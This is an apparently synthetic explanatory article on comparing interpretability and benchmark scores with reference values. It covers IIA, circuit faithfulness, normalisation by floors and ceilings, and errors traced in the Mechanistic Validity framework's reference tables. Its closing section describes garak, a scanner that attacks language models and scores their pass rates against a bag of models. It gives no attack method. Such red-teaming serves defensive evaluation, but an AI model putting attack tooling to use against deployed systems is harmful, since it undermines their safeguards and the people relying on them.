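# Comparing interpretability and benchmark scores with published reference values, and re-measuring those values on matched distributions

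## Scores, reference values and matched distributions

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of questions that a language model answers correctly. An interpretability score measures how well an explanation of a model's internal workings fits what the model does. To make sense of either score, a reader needs a reference value, which is a published number to compare it with, such as an earlier model's accuracy on the same questions. The comparison is only as good as the match between the conditions under which the two numbers were measured, and researchers sometimes have to re-measure the reference value to check that match.

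How good a score looks depends on the values it is compared with. Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets out a framework for judging claims about mechanisms inside neural networks, gives a worked example about how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The example uses a score of 0.48 for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often swapping an internal representation between two inputs changes a network's output as a hypothesis predicts. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M3 — Baseline Separation* compares this score with baselines that are illustrative, not measured. If random vectors put through the same procedure score 0.44, then 0.48 is hardly better than noise. It is a finding if random vectors score 0.31 and an untrained copy of the network scores 0.22. The site gives 0.40 to 0.60 as the published range for this task, which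 would make 0.48 competitive. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* also lists 0.86 to 0.95 for the best method on a public interpretability benchmark. A score of 0.48 looks poor by comparison, although those values come from other tasks and models.

The floor is the score that chance or an uninformative method would reach, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The ceiling is the score that counts as full success. It need not be 1, and could instead be the accuracy of a group of experts on that test. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that a model's performance on a task strongly constrains its IIA. An IIA of 0.48 would therefore be weak for a model that almost always gets the task right, but might be near the best one could expect for a model that gets it right half the time. A normalised score is a raw score rescaled by its floor, its ceiling or the results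 of a group of reference models. On the four-option test with a ceiling of 1, a raw 0.25 becomes 0 and a raw 1 stays at 1.

In these comparisons, calibration means placing a raw score on a scale of known reference values. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M5 — Calibration* calls for a sentence stating whether the score is above, within or below the published range for the task and model. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. In that sense, a well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 per cent. The two senses are largely unrelated, since a model's confidence can be well calibrated even when there are no reference values for its benchmark score.

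### What the interpretability scores measure

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a task. The most studied example in language models is GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

To test such a claim, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves as before. Ablating a component means replacing its activation (the numbers it passes on for a given input) in order to remove its information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the main ways to do this. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which removes all of the component's information and can push the model into states far from its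 normal ones. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation from a different prompt, for example one with three unrelated names. These last two methods remove only what varies from prompt to prompt, so they preserve the information that some name should come next but remove the information about which name.

The usual measure of what remains in the IOI case is the logit difference, the model's raw output score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Mechanistic Validity lists a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of the full model's score, which is treated as the ceiling.

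Faithfulness concerns which components do the work. IIA tests a claim about what they represent. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain group of activations stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The test then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on a base sentence with a singular subject.
2. Run it on a source sentence with a plural subject, and record the activations in question.
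3. Run the base sentence again with those recorded activations in place of its own.
4. Check whether the verb turns plural, as the hypothesis predicts.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA as the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the hypothesis agree:

IIA = (swaps where the network's output matches the hypothesis's output) ÷ (all swaps tested)

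A network can do its task perfectly and still have an IIA below 1 if it doesn't compute its answers in exactly the way the hypothesis describes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs correctly in all four cases. The hypothesis has two internal variables, each tested on 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, for a total of 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the predicted one in six swaps, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

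In larger models the information rarely sits in a few identifiable units, so researchers train a map to find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments*, learns a rotation of the activations and swaps directions in the rotated space. The floor depends heavily on how much freedom the map has. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with flexible non-linear maps and reached 100 per cent IIA on the IOI task in language models with random weights. Because these models had learned nothing, the perfect score is evidence about the map. Trained and untrained models did differ in the same experiments, as the complexity of the map needed for perfect IIA fell during training, but the IIA figure alone would not show this.

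Sparse autoencoders need a different kind of score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a model's activations using a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. One latent might be active mainly on the vocabulary of contract law. The latents come without labels, and there are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. One model reads passages where a latent is active and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict when the latent is active on held-out passages. The autointerpretability score measures how accurate those predictions are. A description such as "contract law" scores high if the latent is active on contracts and inactive elsewhere.

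van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four versions of this score. In simulation, the predicting model estimates the latent's activation word by word, and the score is the correlation with the real activations, with chance at 0. In detection, it sorts whole passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not, on a scale where chance is 0.5. Fuzzing asks whether marked words within a passage really are the ones that belong to the latent, and purity asks whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. A score of 0.48 would therefore be well above chance in simulation and slightly below it in detection, though both go by the name of autointerpretability.

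### What a score is an estimate of

A reported score comes from a sample, but readers care about the estimand, which is the quantity in a defined population that the score estimates. If a model solves 60 of 100 algebra problems, the estimate is 0.60, and the estimand might be its success rate on all algebra problems of that kind.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a clinical trial to show why two scores must estimate the same quantity to be comparable. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on standard care. These percentages are evidence about the survival rates in the patient population (the estimands), which determine whether the treatment is better. If the 65 per cent were a two-year survival rate instead, the estimands would differ and the comparison would be worthless,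 even with a million patients and a statistically significant difference. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this mistake is common with published rates of successful attacks on AI systems, where one rate may count a single attempt per request and another the best of several.

A single accuracy figure can estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates are similar, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST's analysis indicates that two models can differ significantly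 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a higher score on the test may not establish that a model is better at the subject.

### Four sources of a gap

Two reported scores can differ because of the models, the inputs, the procedure or sampling noise. Readers usually want to know only which model is more capable or has the more faithful circuit, but the difference is a single number to which all four sources may contribute.

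A score can change a lot when only the inputs change. *Interpretability at Scale* tested hypotheses about how Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, solves a simple numerical task. One hypothesis had a best IIA of 0.86. The IIA for the same hypothesis dropped sharply on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, and rose above 0.86 on inputs that it gets right. The pattern of scores across the network stayed similar on the inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, which suggests that it used the same mechanism in both cases. Someone comparing the two scores without knowing that the inputs differed might have concluded that they came from different mechanisms or different models.

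The remedy is to use matched distributions, which means sampling the inputs for both scores by the same rule. Two sets of IOI prompts are matched if they use the same sentence templates and their names are picked at random from the same list, even if the individual prompts differ.

Procedure covers everything the experimenters do with the inputs once they have them. Miller and colleagues tabulated the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. When they varied such choices on the IOI circuit, its faithfulness moved well away from the published value, in some cases to more than 100 per cent. For benchmarks, much of the procedure is determined by the harness, the software that prompts a model, runs it on a benchmark and scores its answers. One harness might show the model five worked examples before each question while another shows none. Chouldechova and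 colleagues say that the settings that govern a system's responses include the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is) and the limit on response length. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, NIST describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

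A matched setup uses the same prompts, intervention, scoring rule, decoding settings and software for both scores. An example would be two accuracies measured with the same version of a harness and identical settings. A matched setup does not guarantee a fair comparison across models. Mechanistic Validity points out that absolute logit differences change with model size, so a scale that suits GPT-2 small may be misleading for GPT-2 medium.

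Sampling noise is the variation in a score when researchers repeat the same procedure on a fresh draw of inputs. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a faithfulness score of 0.87 on 50 prompts, which could have a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.15. Another circuit's score of 0.75 would then not be clearly lower. van der Ben and colleagues found a more serious case in SAE scores. When they redrew the example passages from the same collection of text, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as chance would predict for three of the four scoring methods.

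More data reduces sampling noise but not the other sources of error, so error bars give less protection than they seem to. Chouldechova and colleagues emphasize systematic mismeasurement because, when inputs or procedures don't match, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

### Two kinds of re-measurement

Re-measurement means computing a published quantity again, such as faithfulness on the IOI circuit test. Researchers do this for two purposes, and the meaning of the result depends on the purpose.

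One kind of re-measurement repeats the original conditions as exactly as possible, with the same model, inputs, procedure and software, to test whether the number reproduces. If a published faithfulness of 87 per cent comes out at 60 per cent and sampling noise cannot account for the difference, then either someone made an error or the published description omits a setting that matters. If the number does reproduce, it correctly reports what happened under those conditions, but it may still be the wrong reference value for a score measured on other prompts.

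The other kind uses matched conditions and tests whether the comparison holds. For the 0.48 on subject–verb agreement, this would mean running the methods behind the published range of 0.40 to 0.60 on the same sentences, at the same place in the same network, with the same scoring rule. If they then scored 0.70, the 0.48 would no longer be competitive. The published range could still be correct, because it was measured under different conditions.

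Sutter and colleagues show how a matched comparison can change what a published result means. They reran the original DAS experiments with more flexible maps. In the original results for a task about whether pairs of items are equal, the network's first layer was easier to align with the hypotheses than later layers were, which could be read as evidence of where the network does the computation. With the more flexible maps, that pattern disappeared. Non-linear maps also raised the IIA of networks with random weights above 80 per cent. These results don't make the original measurements incorrect, but they mean that the first layer's advantage depends on the choice of map, and that a score from a flexible map needs to be compared with an untrained network's score under the same map.

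If a team re-measures a published value only under matched conditions and gets a different number, it can't tell whether the new conditions changed the score or the original result was never reproducible. Repeating the measurement under the original conditions first, where the code and data allow it, helps distinguish these explanations.

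## How an audit places a score against published values

To audit an interpretability claim is to check how much of it the evidence supports. One step is to compare each score with published values, and Mechanistic Validity sets out a procedure for this. Mechanistic Validity is a project website, not a peer-reviewed standard. Its pages name no authors, and its measurement specification is dated 16 May 2026. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, writes that the field lacks a standardised statistical framework for validating such claims, and proposes a different procedure, in which researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data.

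The Mechanistic Validity framework sorts existing measurement methods under five kinds of validity and adds no new methods. One kind concerns the measurements themselves and has six criteria, M1 to M6, of which calibration is M5. The framework's *How-To Guides* lists the steps in order: decide what kind of claim to make, choose the methods, compute the baselines, check whether the methods agree, write a verdict, and audit the claim before publishing it. The verdict lists which kinds of evidence exist and gives no overall grade. Calibration matters to the verdict because the framework's *Measurement Theory* requires a comparison with at least one published value before a claim can rise from "causally suggestive" to "mechanistically supported". A wrong reference value could therefore make a claim look better supported than it is.

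### The calibration sentence

For every score, M5 requires a sentence that states where the score falls relative to the published range and names the source of that range. If no value has been published for that task and model, the researcher must say so and propose another comparison.

In the site's example, the IIA of 0.48 for verb agreement was measured at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each word position separately. The finished sentence on Mechanistic Validity's M5 page places this score "within the published transcoder baseline range of 0.40–0.60" and describes it as competitive with the state of the art, provided that control baselines confirm it. A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using only a few active latents at a time.

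The page for M5 calls for a published value on the same task and model, but it also allows the best published range for the metric or a comparison within the project. The Mechanistic Validity specification allows a value from "a comparable task". This gives researchers room to choose a comparison that makes the 0.48 look better or worse, since it looks competitive against one published range and poor against another.

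The range is also wide, so the audit would describe scores of 0.41 and 0.59 in the same words. The score of 0.48 has no confidence interval. The reliability criterion, M1, requires either a 95 per cent interval no more than 0.10 wide or a test–retest reliability of at least 0.7. The widest interval it allows, centred on 0.48, would run from 0.43 to 0.53.

### The random-vector and untrained-model baselines

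A published range shows how other methods have scored, but those scores might themselves be no better than noise. Mechanistic Validity's *E — How to Report a Baseline* therefore requires two control measurements as well:

1. For the random-vector baseline, draw 100 random directions in the space of the model's activations, run the IIA test with each in place of the direction that supposedly carries the information, and report the mean, the standard deviation and the 95th percentile.
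2. For the untrained-model baseline, run the test on three copies of the network with random weights, using prompts from the same distribution, and report the mean and standard deviation.

Subtracting each mean from the score gives two gaps. The first indicates how much better the chosen direction does than an arbitrary one, and the second indicates how much of the score depends on training. Under the specification, the score must exceed the random-vector baseline by more than 0.10.

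For the example score of 0.48, *Measurement Theory* assumes baselines of 0.38 for random vectors and 0.33 for an untrained model. The gaps are then 0.10 and 0.15, which *Mechanistic Validity* describes as "a real but modest signal", but under the specification's rule a gap of exactly 0.10 narrowly fails. Other pages assume different baselines, and the specification gives a floor of roughly 0.10 to 0.15 for IIA, which would make the gap at least 0.33. The verdict depends on which of these values is closest to the true baseline, and the baseline guide marks both controls for the 0.48 score as "NOT YET COMPUTED".

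The floor could be higher than 0.48. Suppose the two subjects are both singular or both plural in half of the sentence pairs. A swap with no effect on the model would match the prediction for that half, so it would score 0.5 if the model always chose the right verb form. Swapping along a single random direction might well have almost no effect.

The recipe is also inconsistent about how to use the random vectors. In its opening description they replace the activations, but in its steps they are directions along which to swap. The two procedures could give different floors. Neither trains a map on noise, although the guide's reason for the control is that a flexible map can fit noise. The untrained-model baseline tests that more directly, because researchers train the map afresh on a network that has learned nothing.

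*Measurement Theory* recommends labelling scores that have no controls "Uncalibrated score; baselines pending". It also requires a confidence interval and a random-vector baseline for any verdict above "proposed", the lowest level. By those rules, the 0.48 is not yet a competitive result. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* similarly treats the score as a measurement whose value as evidence depends on the two baselines, a control on another task and replication across random seeds.

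### Tracing the range of 0.40 to 0.60

The site's pages give different sources for the range. On the M5 page, the table lists the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and unspecified "transcoder papers", while the example lists MIB and "Lazo et al. 2025". The specification cites only Lazo, and the baseline guide lists "Published (multiple)".

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) cannot be the source. It compares methods for finding circuits and internal variables on a common set of tasks, which covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. It doesn't include verb agreement or test any transcoders. For GPT-2 small, the tests of internal variables cover only IOI and use mean squared error instead of IIA, so the best method's errors on the two variables, 2.20 and 2.08, can't be compared with 0.48.

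The site's higher range, 0.86 to 0.95 for distributed alignment search (DAS), has a similar problem. The baseline guide assigns it to IOI in GPT-2 small, and *Measurement Theory* assigns it to verb agreement in the same model. The only matching pair in the main results of Mueller and colleagues is 86 and 95 per cent, for DAS on a multiple-choice task in a different model, Qwen-2.5. The 86 is an average over the network's layers and the 95 is the score at the best layer, so they are two summaries of one experiment. DAS averages in the same results go as low as 31 per cent, for the carried digit in two-digit addition. The site also cites MIB for an IIA of 0.60 to 0.75 with raw neurons on IOI in GPT-2 small, but MIB again has only squared errors there.

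Searches found no paper by Lazo on verb agreement in GPT-2. The site also cites Lazo for a circuit that scores 0.65 where the full model scores 0.70. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, reports the same two scores, so that paper may be the intended source. But Africa did not measure IIA, use transcoders, or analyze MLPs, so the paper can't provide a range for a score at the layer 8 MLP.

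The range may still come from a transcoder paper that the site does not identify. Until someone finds that paper, a reader cannot check whether its inputs and scoring rule match those behind the 0.48. It would be better to follow M5's fallback and state that there is no known published value for this task, model and method, then propose a comparison, such as running a transcoder and DAS on the same sentences at layer 8.

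### Checking the other rows

The two values from Africa's paper, 0.65 for the circuit and 0.70 for the model, are accuracies, though most versions of the table list them as logit differences. Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right verb form gets a higher score than the wrong one. The site divides 0.65 by 0.70 and reports that the circuit recovers 93 per cent of the model's performance. But guessing would score 0.5, and above that level the circuit keeps 0.15 of the model's 0.20, or 75 per cent.

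A bigger problem is that the prompts in this row come only from Africa's base setting, in which every subject is a single name, such as "Alice", and the choice is between "walks" and "walk". A circuit that favoured "walks" whatever the subject would do well on these prompts. When Africa extended the circuit from 12 attention heads to 23 to handle plural subjects, the larger circuit scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing, while the full model scored 0.88. The 93 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the circuit makes verbs agree with subjects. Africa is also cautious about the low scores, because the search added heads one at a time and could have missed heads that work only in combination.

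Even the full model's accuracy of 0.70 is uncertain. In a separate test of 100 prompts from the base setting, Africa reports 0.63 for the full model, which would make the circuit more accurate than the full model. Sampling noise could explain the difference, since an accuracy near 0.65 on 100 prompts has a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 0.09. The specification lists a different accuracy for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, 95 to 97 per cent, from BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that test grammar. A new accuracy of 0.85 would be well above 0.70 but well below the BLiMP range.

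In the row for the Greater-Than task, the reported recovery does not quite match the circuit's score divided by the full model's. In this task, GPT-2 small has to continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. The score is the probability the model gives to valid endings minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. The table lists 81.7 per cent for the full model, 72.7 per cent for the circuit and a recovery of 89.5 per cent. But 72.7 divided by 81.7 is 89.0 per cent, and rounding in the two inputs could raise that to 89.1 at most. Perhaps the original researchers averaged the recovery over individual prompts, or the figures come from different sets of prompts. Half a percentage point will rarely change a comparison, but anyone computing a new recovery needs to know which calculation to use.

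Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the Greater-Than circuit also leaves unclear what the 72.7 per cent measures. The table presents it as the circuit's score, but according to the case study, running the circuit with everything else ablated was not the original work's main method. A reader would have to check the original paper to find out how the researchers obtained the figure.

For IOI the division is correct, and the resulting 87 per cent is the share of the logit difference that the circuit retains when researchers ablate the rest of the network. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit explains this correctly in one passage, but elsewhere gives 87 per cent as the drop in logit difference when researchers ablate the circuit itself. One result doesn't imply the other, because if the rest of the network could produce half of the logit difference on its own, ablating the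 circuit would cause a drop of only 50 per cent, even though the circuit alone retained 87 per cent. The case study also says that the 87 per cent has no confidence interval and marks its calibration as "Not reported", but the site still uses it as a reference value for other circuits.

Some of the numbers taken from MIB match the paper. On a measure of the distance between circuit and model, where 0 is best, the site lists about 0.75 for random circuits on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.035 for a method that learns which connections to keep. Mueller and colleagues report 0.75 and 0.03. But for a third method, edge attribution patching, the site lists 0.214, while their main results list 0.03. A new method with a distance of 0.10 would therefore have about half the distance of edge attribution patching by the site's figure, but about three times its distance by the paper's.

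The row for gendered pronouns has no number for the circuit, only the statement that it does at least as well as the full model. The baseline guide converts this to a recovery of 100 per cent. The specification puts the same statement beside a full-model accuracy of about 99 per cent on BLiMP, although the page for M5 lists the two as separate results with different metrics. Africa's reference list gives the source, "Mathwin 2023", as an online hackathon entry with "preliminary" in its title. The result may be sound, but readers should know that it is provisional before using it as a standard.

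### What a reference value has to carry

Most of these problems would have come to light sooner if each number had kept its context. A reference value should carry its task, model, metric, inputs, procedure and uncertainty, along with the number of the table or figure where it appears in the source. The verb-agreement row shows how much a short entry leaves out:

| Field | Entry in the baseline guide | Entry completed from Africa |
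|---|---|---|
| Task | Verb agreement (base) | Choosing between two verb forms after a singular name |
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small |
| Metric | Logit difference | Accuracy, with chance at 0.5 |
| Value | 0.65 for the circuit, 0.70 for the full model | The same, with 0.63 for the full model in a separate test |
| Inputs | Not given | Template prompts with regular verbs in the present tense |
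| Procedure | Not given | Resample ablation of every attention head outside a circuit of 12 |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Not given |
| Place in the source | Not given | The table of expanded circuits |

Mechanistic Validity's *Reference* comes close to this rule. It specifies columns for the quantity, value, task, model, source paper, figure or table number, and notes, but inputs, procedure and uncertainty would have to go into the notes. The tables on the calibration pages have even fewer columns, and none of them includes the figure or table number. That column might have prevented the confusion over DAS, since anyone who checked MIB to fill it in would have seen Qwen-2.5 at the top of the results.

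The *Reference* page also provides for a second column for the project's own re-measurement of a published value on a matched distribution. This column is meant to show at a glance whether the published value reproduces, but a matched re-measurement can't show this by itself. Separate columns for repeats under the original conditions and repeats under matched conditions, each with its inputs stated, would be clearer.

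Tables like these are useful despite their errors. Published values are scattered over many papers, and without a shared table, everyone who audits a circuit has to collect them again and may copy one wrongly. Empty cells, or cells marked "NOT YET COMPUTED", also show what work remains, whereas an article that calls a score "competitive with the state of the art" may give the reader nothing to look up. The checks above were possible because the site recorded the numerators, denominators and citations behind its percentages.

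A wrong value in a shared table spreads to every audit that relies on it. Mechanistic Validity has at least four versions of its table, which differ in their metrics, sources and task labels. The baseline guide lists a Python file as the source of its version. If every page drew its values from that file, a correction to the metric for verb agreement would reach all of them.

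## Rescaling a score by a floor and a ceiling

A normalised score shows how far a raw score s lies along the way from the floor b to the ceiling c:

normalised score = (s − b) ÷ (c − b)

The result is 0 at the floor, 1 at the ceiling, negative below the floor and greater than 1 above the ceiling. On a four-option test, a model that answers 40 per cent of questions correctly gets (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.20. The same calculation gave the 75 per cent for Africa's verb-agreement circuit.

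The formula has different names in different fields. For sparse autoencoders it is called "loss recovered", which *SAEBench* (2025) defines using the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss again. The ceiling is the loss of the unmodified model, and the floor is the loss after zero ablation. (Lower losses are better, but the signs cancel in the formula.) Some researchers use mean ablation for the floor instead, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the two versions are not comparable. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the unmodified model, 3.3 with the reconstruction, 10 after zero ablation and 5 after mean ablation. The autoencoder then recovers 96 per cent of the loss with the zero-ablation floor and 85 per cent with the mean-ablation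 floor.

Research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one uses a score called "performance gap recovery". *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines the floor as the weak teacher's error and the ceiling as the error of a strong reference model. The score is the share of the gap between them that the student closes. Because both values come from models, a student whose error stays the same will get a lower score if researchers replace its teacher with a better one.

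### How errors in the floor and ceiling change the result

Write n for the normalised score and g for the gap c − b. Differentiating the formula shows how much n changes when one of its inputs is slightly wrong:

- If s is too high by a small amount e, n is too high by e ÷ g.
- If b is too high by e, n is too low by (1 − n) × e ÷ g.
- If c is too high by e, n is too low by n × e ÷ g.

An error in either the floor or the ceiling therefore matters most for scores near that reference value. All three effects have g in the denominator, so halving the gap doubles them. In the examples below, the raw score is always 0.50, halfway between the floor and the ceiling, so the correct normalised score is also 0.50.

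| Floor and ceiling | Floor 0.02 too high | Ceiling 0.02 too high | Raw score 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

For Africa's circuit, lowering the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.63, the full model's score on the separate test, raises the normalised score from 75 per cent to 115 per cent.

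Sampling noise grows in the same way. If the errors in s, b and c are independent, with standard errors σs, σb and σc, the standard error of n is approximately

√(σs² + (1 − n)²σb² + n²σc²) ÷ g

The circuit's score and the full model's score are often not independent, because researchers measure both on the same prompts. It is then better to resample the prompts many times, recompute the whole ratio each time and see how much it varies.

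When the floor and ceiling are almost equal, a tiny change in the score becomes a large percentage, which can make the ratio useless. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) describes this problem in activation patching, in which researchers corrupt a model's input and then restore the original activations at one layer. The floor is the score on the corrupted input, and the ceiling is the score on the clean one. The paper's main results therefore measure how often the patched model still ranks the right text above the wrong one. This measure has a fixed chance level of 0.5 and doesn't involve dividing by the gap, but it ignores how large the model's preference is.

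Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, built a scale with controls at both ends. They studied speech models in fifteen languages and scored how closely the arrangement of vowels inside each model matches their arrangement in acoustic measurements. The floor was the median score of networks with random weights, 0.5024. The ceiling was the score of the acoustic measurements against themselves, 0.99997. Pre-trained speech and audio models scored 0.9003, about 80 per cent of the way up this scale, and simple spectral features that involve no learning scored 0.8535, about 71 per cent. They did not use named models for either end because they meant to use the scale to judge differences between models.

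They could also choose between three similarity measures, whose gaps between floor and ceiling were 0.498, 0.333 and 0.174, and chose the one with the widest gap. An error of 0.01 in a raw score is 2 per cent of the widest gap but almost 6 per cent of the narrowest. A model trained only on images scored 0.3298, well below the untrained networks, so even a carefully chosen floor is not necessarily the lowest possible score.

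### Chance correction in genomics

A floor close to zero is easy to forget. Han and Kim (2026) examine a case from genomics in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*. Transcription factors are proteins that help switch genes on and off, and each tends to bind to DNA at a short characteristic sequence called a motif. Researchers train networks to predict whether a given factor binds to a stretch of DNA, then use an attribution method to estimate how much each position contributed to the prediction. If the network has learned to recognise the motif, the positions with the highest attributions should lie on it.

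Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, score this by finding the stretch of DNA with the highest total attribution, out of all stretches as long as the motif. The score is the fraction of the motif that this stretch covers. A stretch picked at random would sometimes cover part of the motif by luck. In a window of N positions, a stretch of length L can start in N − L + 1 places. One of these covers the whole motif, two cover all but one position, two cover all but two, and so on. Added together, these fractions come to L, provided that the motif is not too close to the edge of the window. The average is therefore

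chance overlap = L ÷ (N − L + 1)

Han and Kim calculated the chance overlap for 268 transcription factors with windows of 512 positions. It ranges from 0.0118 for the shortest motifs (6 positions) to 0.0427 for the longest (21 positions). This 3.6-fold spread affects every comparison of raw scores between factors, even though it doesn't depend on what any network has learned.

To correct for it, Han and Kim use (s − π) ÷ (1 − π), where π is the chance level. This is the rescaling formula with a ceiling of 1. For π they do not use the chance overlap above, which assumes that the motif could be anywhere in the window. Motifs tend to be near the middle, because researchers centre the windows on binding sites, so a method that always picked the middle would do better than the formula suggests. Han and Kim instead simulated the chance level from the actual positions of the motifs. For a factor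 called CTCF, this raises it from 0.0385 to 0.0697, and the corrected score is

(0.586 − 0.0697) ÷ (1 − 0.0697) = 0.555

For TBP, another factor, it is

(0.013 − 0.0531) ÷ (1 − 0.0531) = −0.042

Han and Kim treat the negative score as uninformative rather than as a sign that the attributions avoid the motif. With the simpler formula, the scores would have been 0.569 and −0.018. The choice of floor makes little difference here because the gap between floor and ceiling is wide.

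Zhou and colleagues had chosen five factors for three kinds of test. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy. GATA1 tested whether the methods could locate a short motif. SP1 and TBP tested whether they could pick out a motif from DNA with an unusual mix of letters. According to Han and Kim, the published study found good recovery for the easy factors, worse recovery for GATA1, and almost none for SP1 and TBP. Their own results are as follows:

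| Factor | Purpose in the original study | Raw score | Chance level | Corrected score | Corrected scores over repeated training runs, on a held-out chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Easy case | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.503 to 0.678 |
| GATA1 | Short motif | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 | 0.271 to 0.491 |
| MAX | Easy case | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 | 0.276 to 0.326 |
| TBP | Mix of letters | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 | −0.022 to 0.006 |
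| SP1 | Mix of letters | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 | −0.022 to 0.001 |

The three classes become two groups, with CTCF, GATA1 and MAX well above chance and the other two factors at chance. Han and Kim attribute this to the correction, but GATA1 also has higher raw scores than MAX, and the correction doesn't change the order of the top three. Most of the regrouping seems to come from re-measuring the factors on different networks. The original results also separated the classes less clearly than Han and Kim's summary suggests. Zhou and colleagues report median scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for both GATA1 and MAX, so one of the easy factors already scored no better than the hard one.

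The form of the correction also matters. As a check, Han and Kim read the original scores off a published plot and divided them by the uniform chance level. CTCF came out at 15.3 times chance and MAX at 15.4 times, so they look equally good. But their raw scores were about 0.59 and 0.31, and the subtraction formula would give about 0.57 and 0.29. Division favours MAX because its motif is shorter and its chance level is lower.

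The chance-level scores for TBP and SP1 may not be failures of the attribution method. Han and Kim's TBP network, where a high output means that it predicts binding, had an average output of 0.983 for random DNA and 0.745 for real binding sites. This network is probably not relying on the motif, so an attribution method that does not highlight the motif could be describing the network correctly.

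These results call for caution, partly because Han and Kim's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Han and Kim trained their own versions of two networks and used one attribution method, while the scores in the published plot come from a third network and five methods. The preprint also gives conflicting sources for the corrected scores in its main table. The caption attributes them to Han and Kim's own models, but the limitations section attributes them to the published plot.

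GATA1's second place is uncertain, since its lowest score across the repeated runs is slightly below MAX's lowest. The runs do support the division into two groups, because the lowest score in the upper group is 0.271 and the highest in the lower group is 0.006.

### Normalising by a group of models

For some tests, nobody knows what score is realistically attainable, so the performance of other models is the most useful guide. One example is garak, an open-source scanner that attacks a language model in various ways and records its pass rate, the share of attempts that fail to produce the unwanted behaviour. garak's *Calibration* explains how the scanner compares this rate with the results of a "bag" of current models:

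Z-score = (model's pass rate − bag's mean pass rate) ÷ bag's standard deviation

The scanner computes a separate Z-score for each pairing of an attack with a detector, the component that decides whether the attack succeeded. A Z-score of +1 means the model did one standard deviation better than the bag's average. Scores between −0.125 and +0.125 count as "competitive".

The developers want enough models in the bag for usable statistics but few enough to test practically. They look for recent models in three size ranges: 1 to 10 billion parameters, 11 to 99 billion, and 100 billion or more. They include at most two from any provider and prefer models with openly available weights, which are the easiest to test. A Z-score of 0 therefore means average only for the bag, which is not a random sample of the models in use.

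When the developers renew the bag, a model's Z-score can change even if the model does not. A model with a pass rate of 60 per cent has a Z-score of +1 if the bag has a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. If newer models raise the bag's mean to 75 per cent with the same spread, the model's Z-score falls to −1.5. The developers acknowledge that old models are weak competition, but that frequent updates make it hard to compare results over time. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that "No garak score is stable over time" and that the overall score for an unchanged model will most likely get worse with later versions of garak. It advises comparing overall scores only when the version and configuration are the same.

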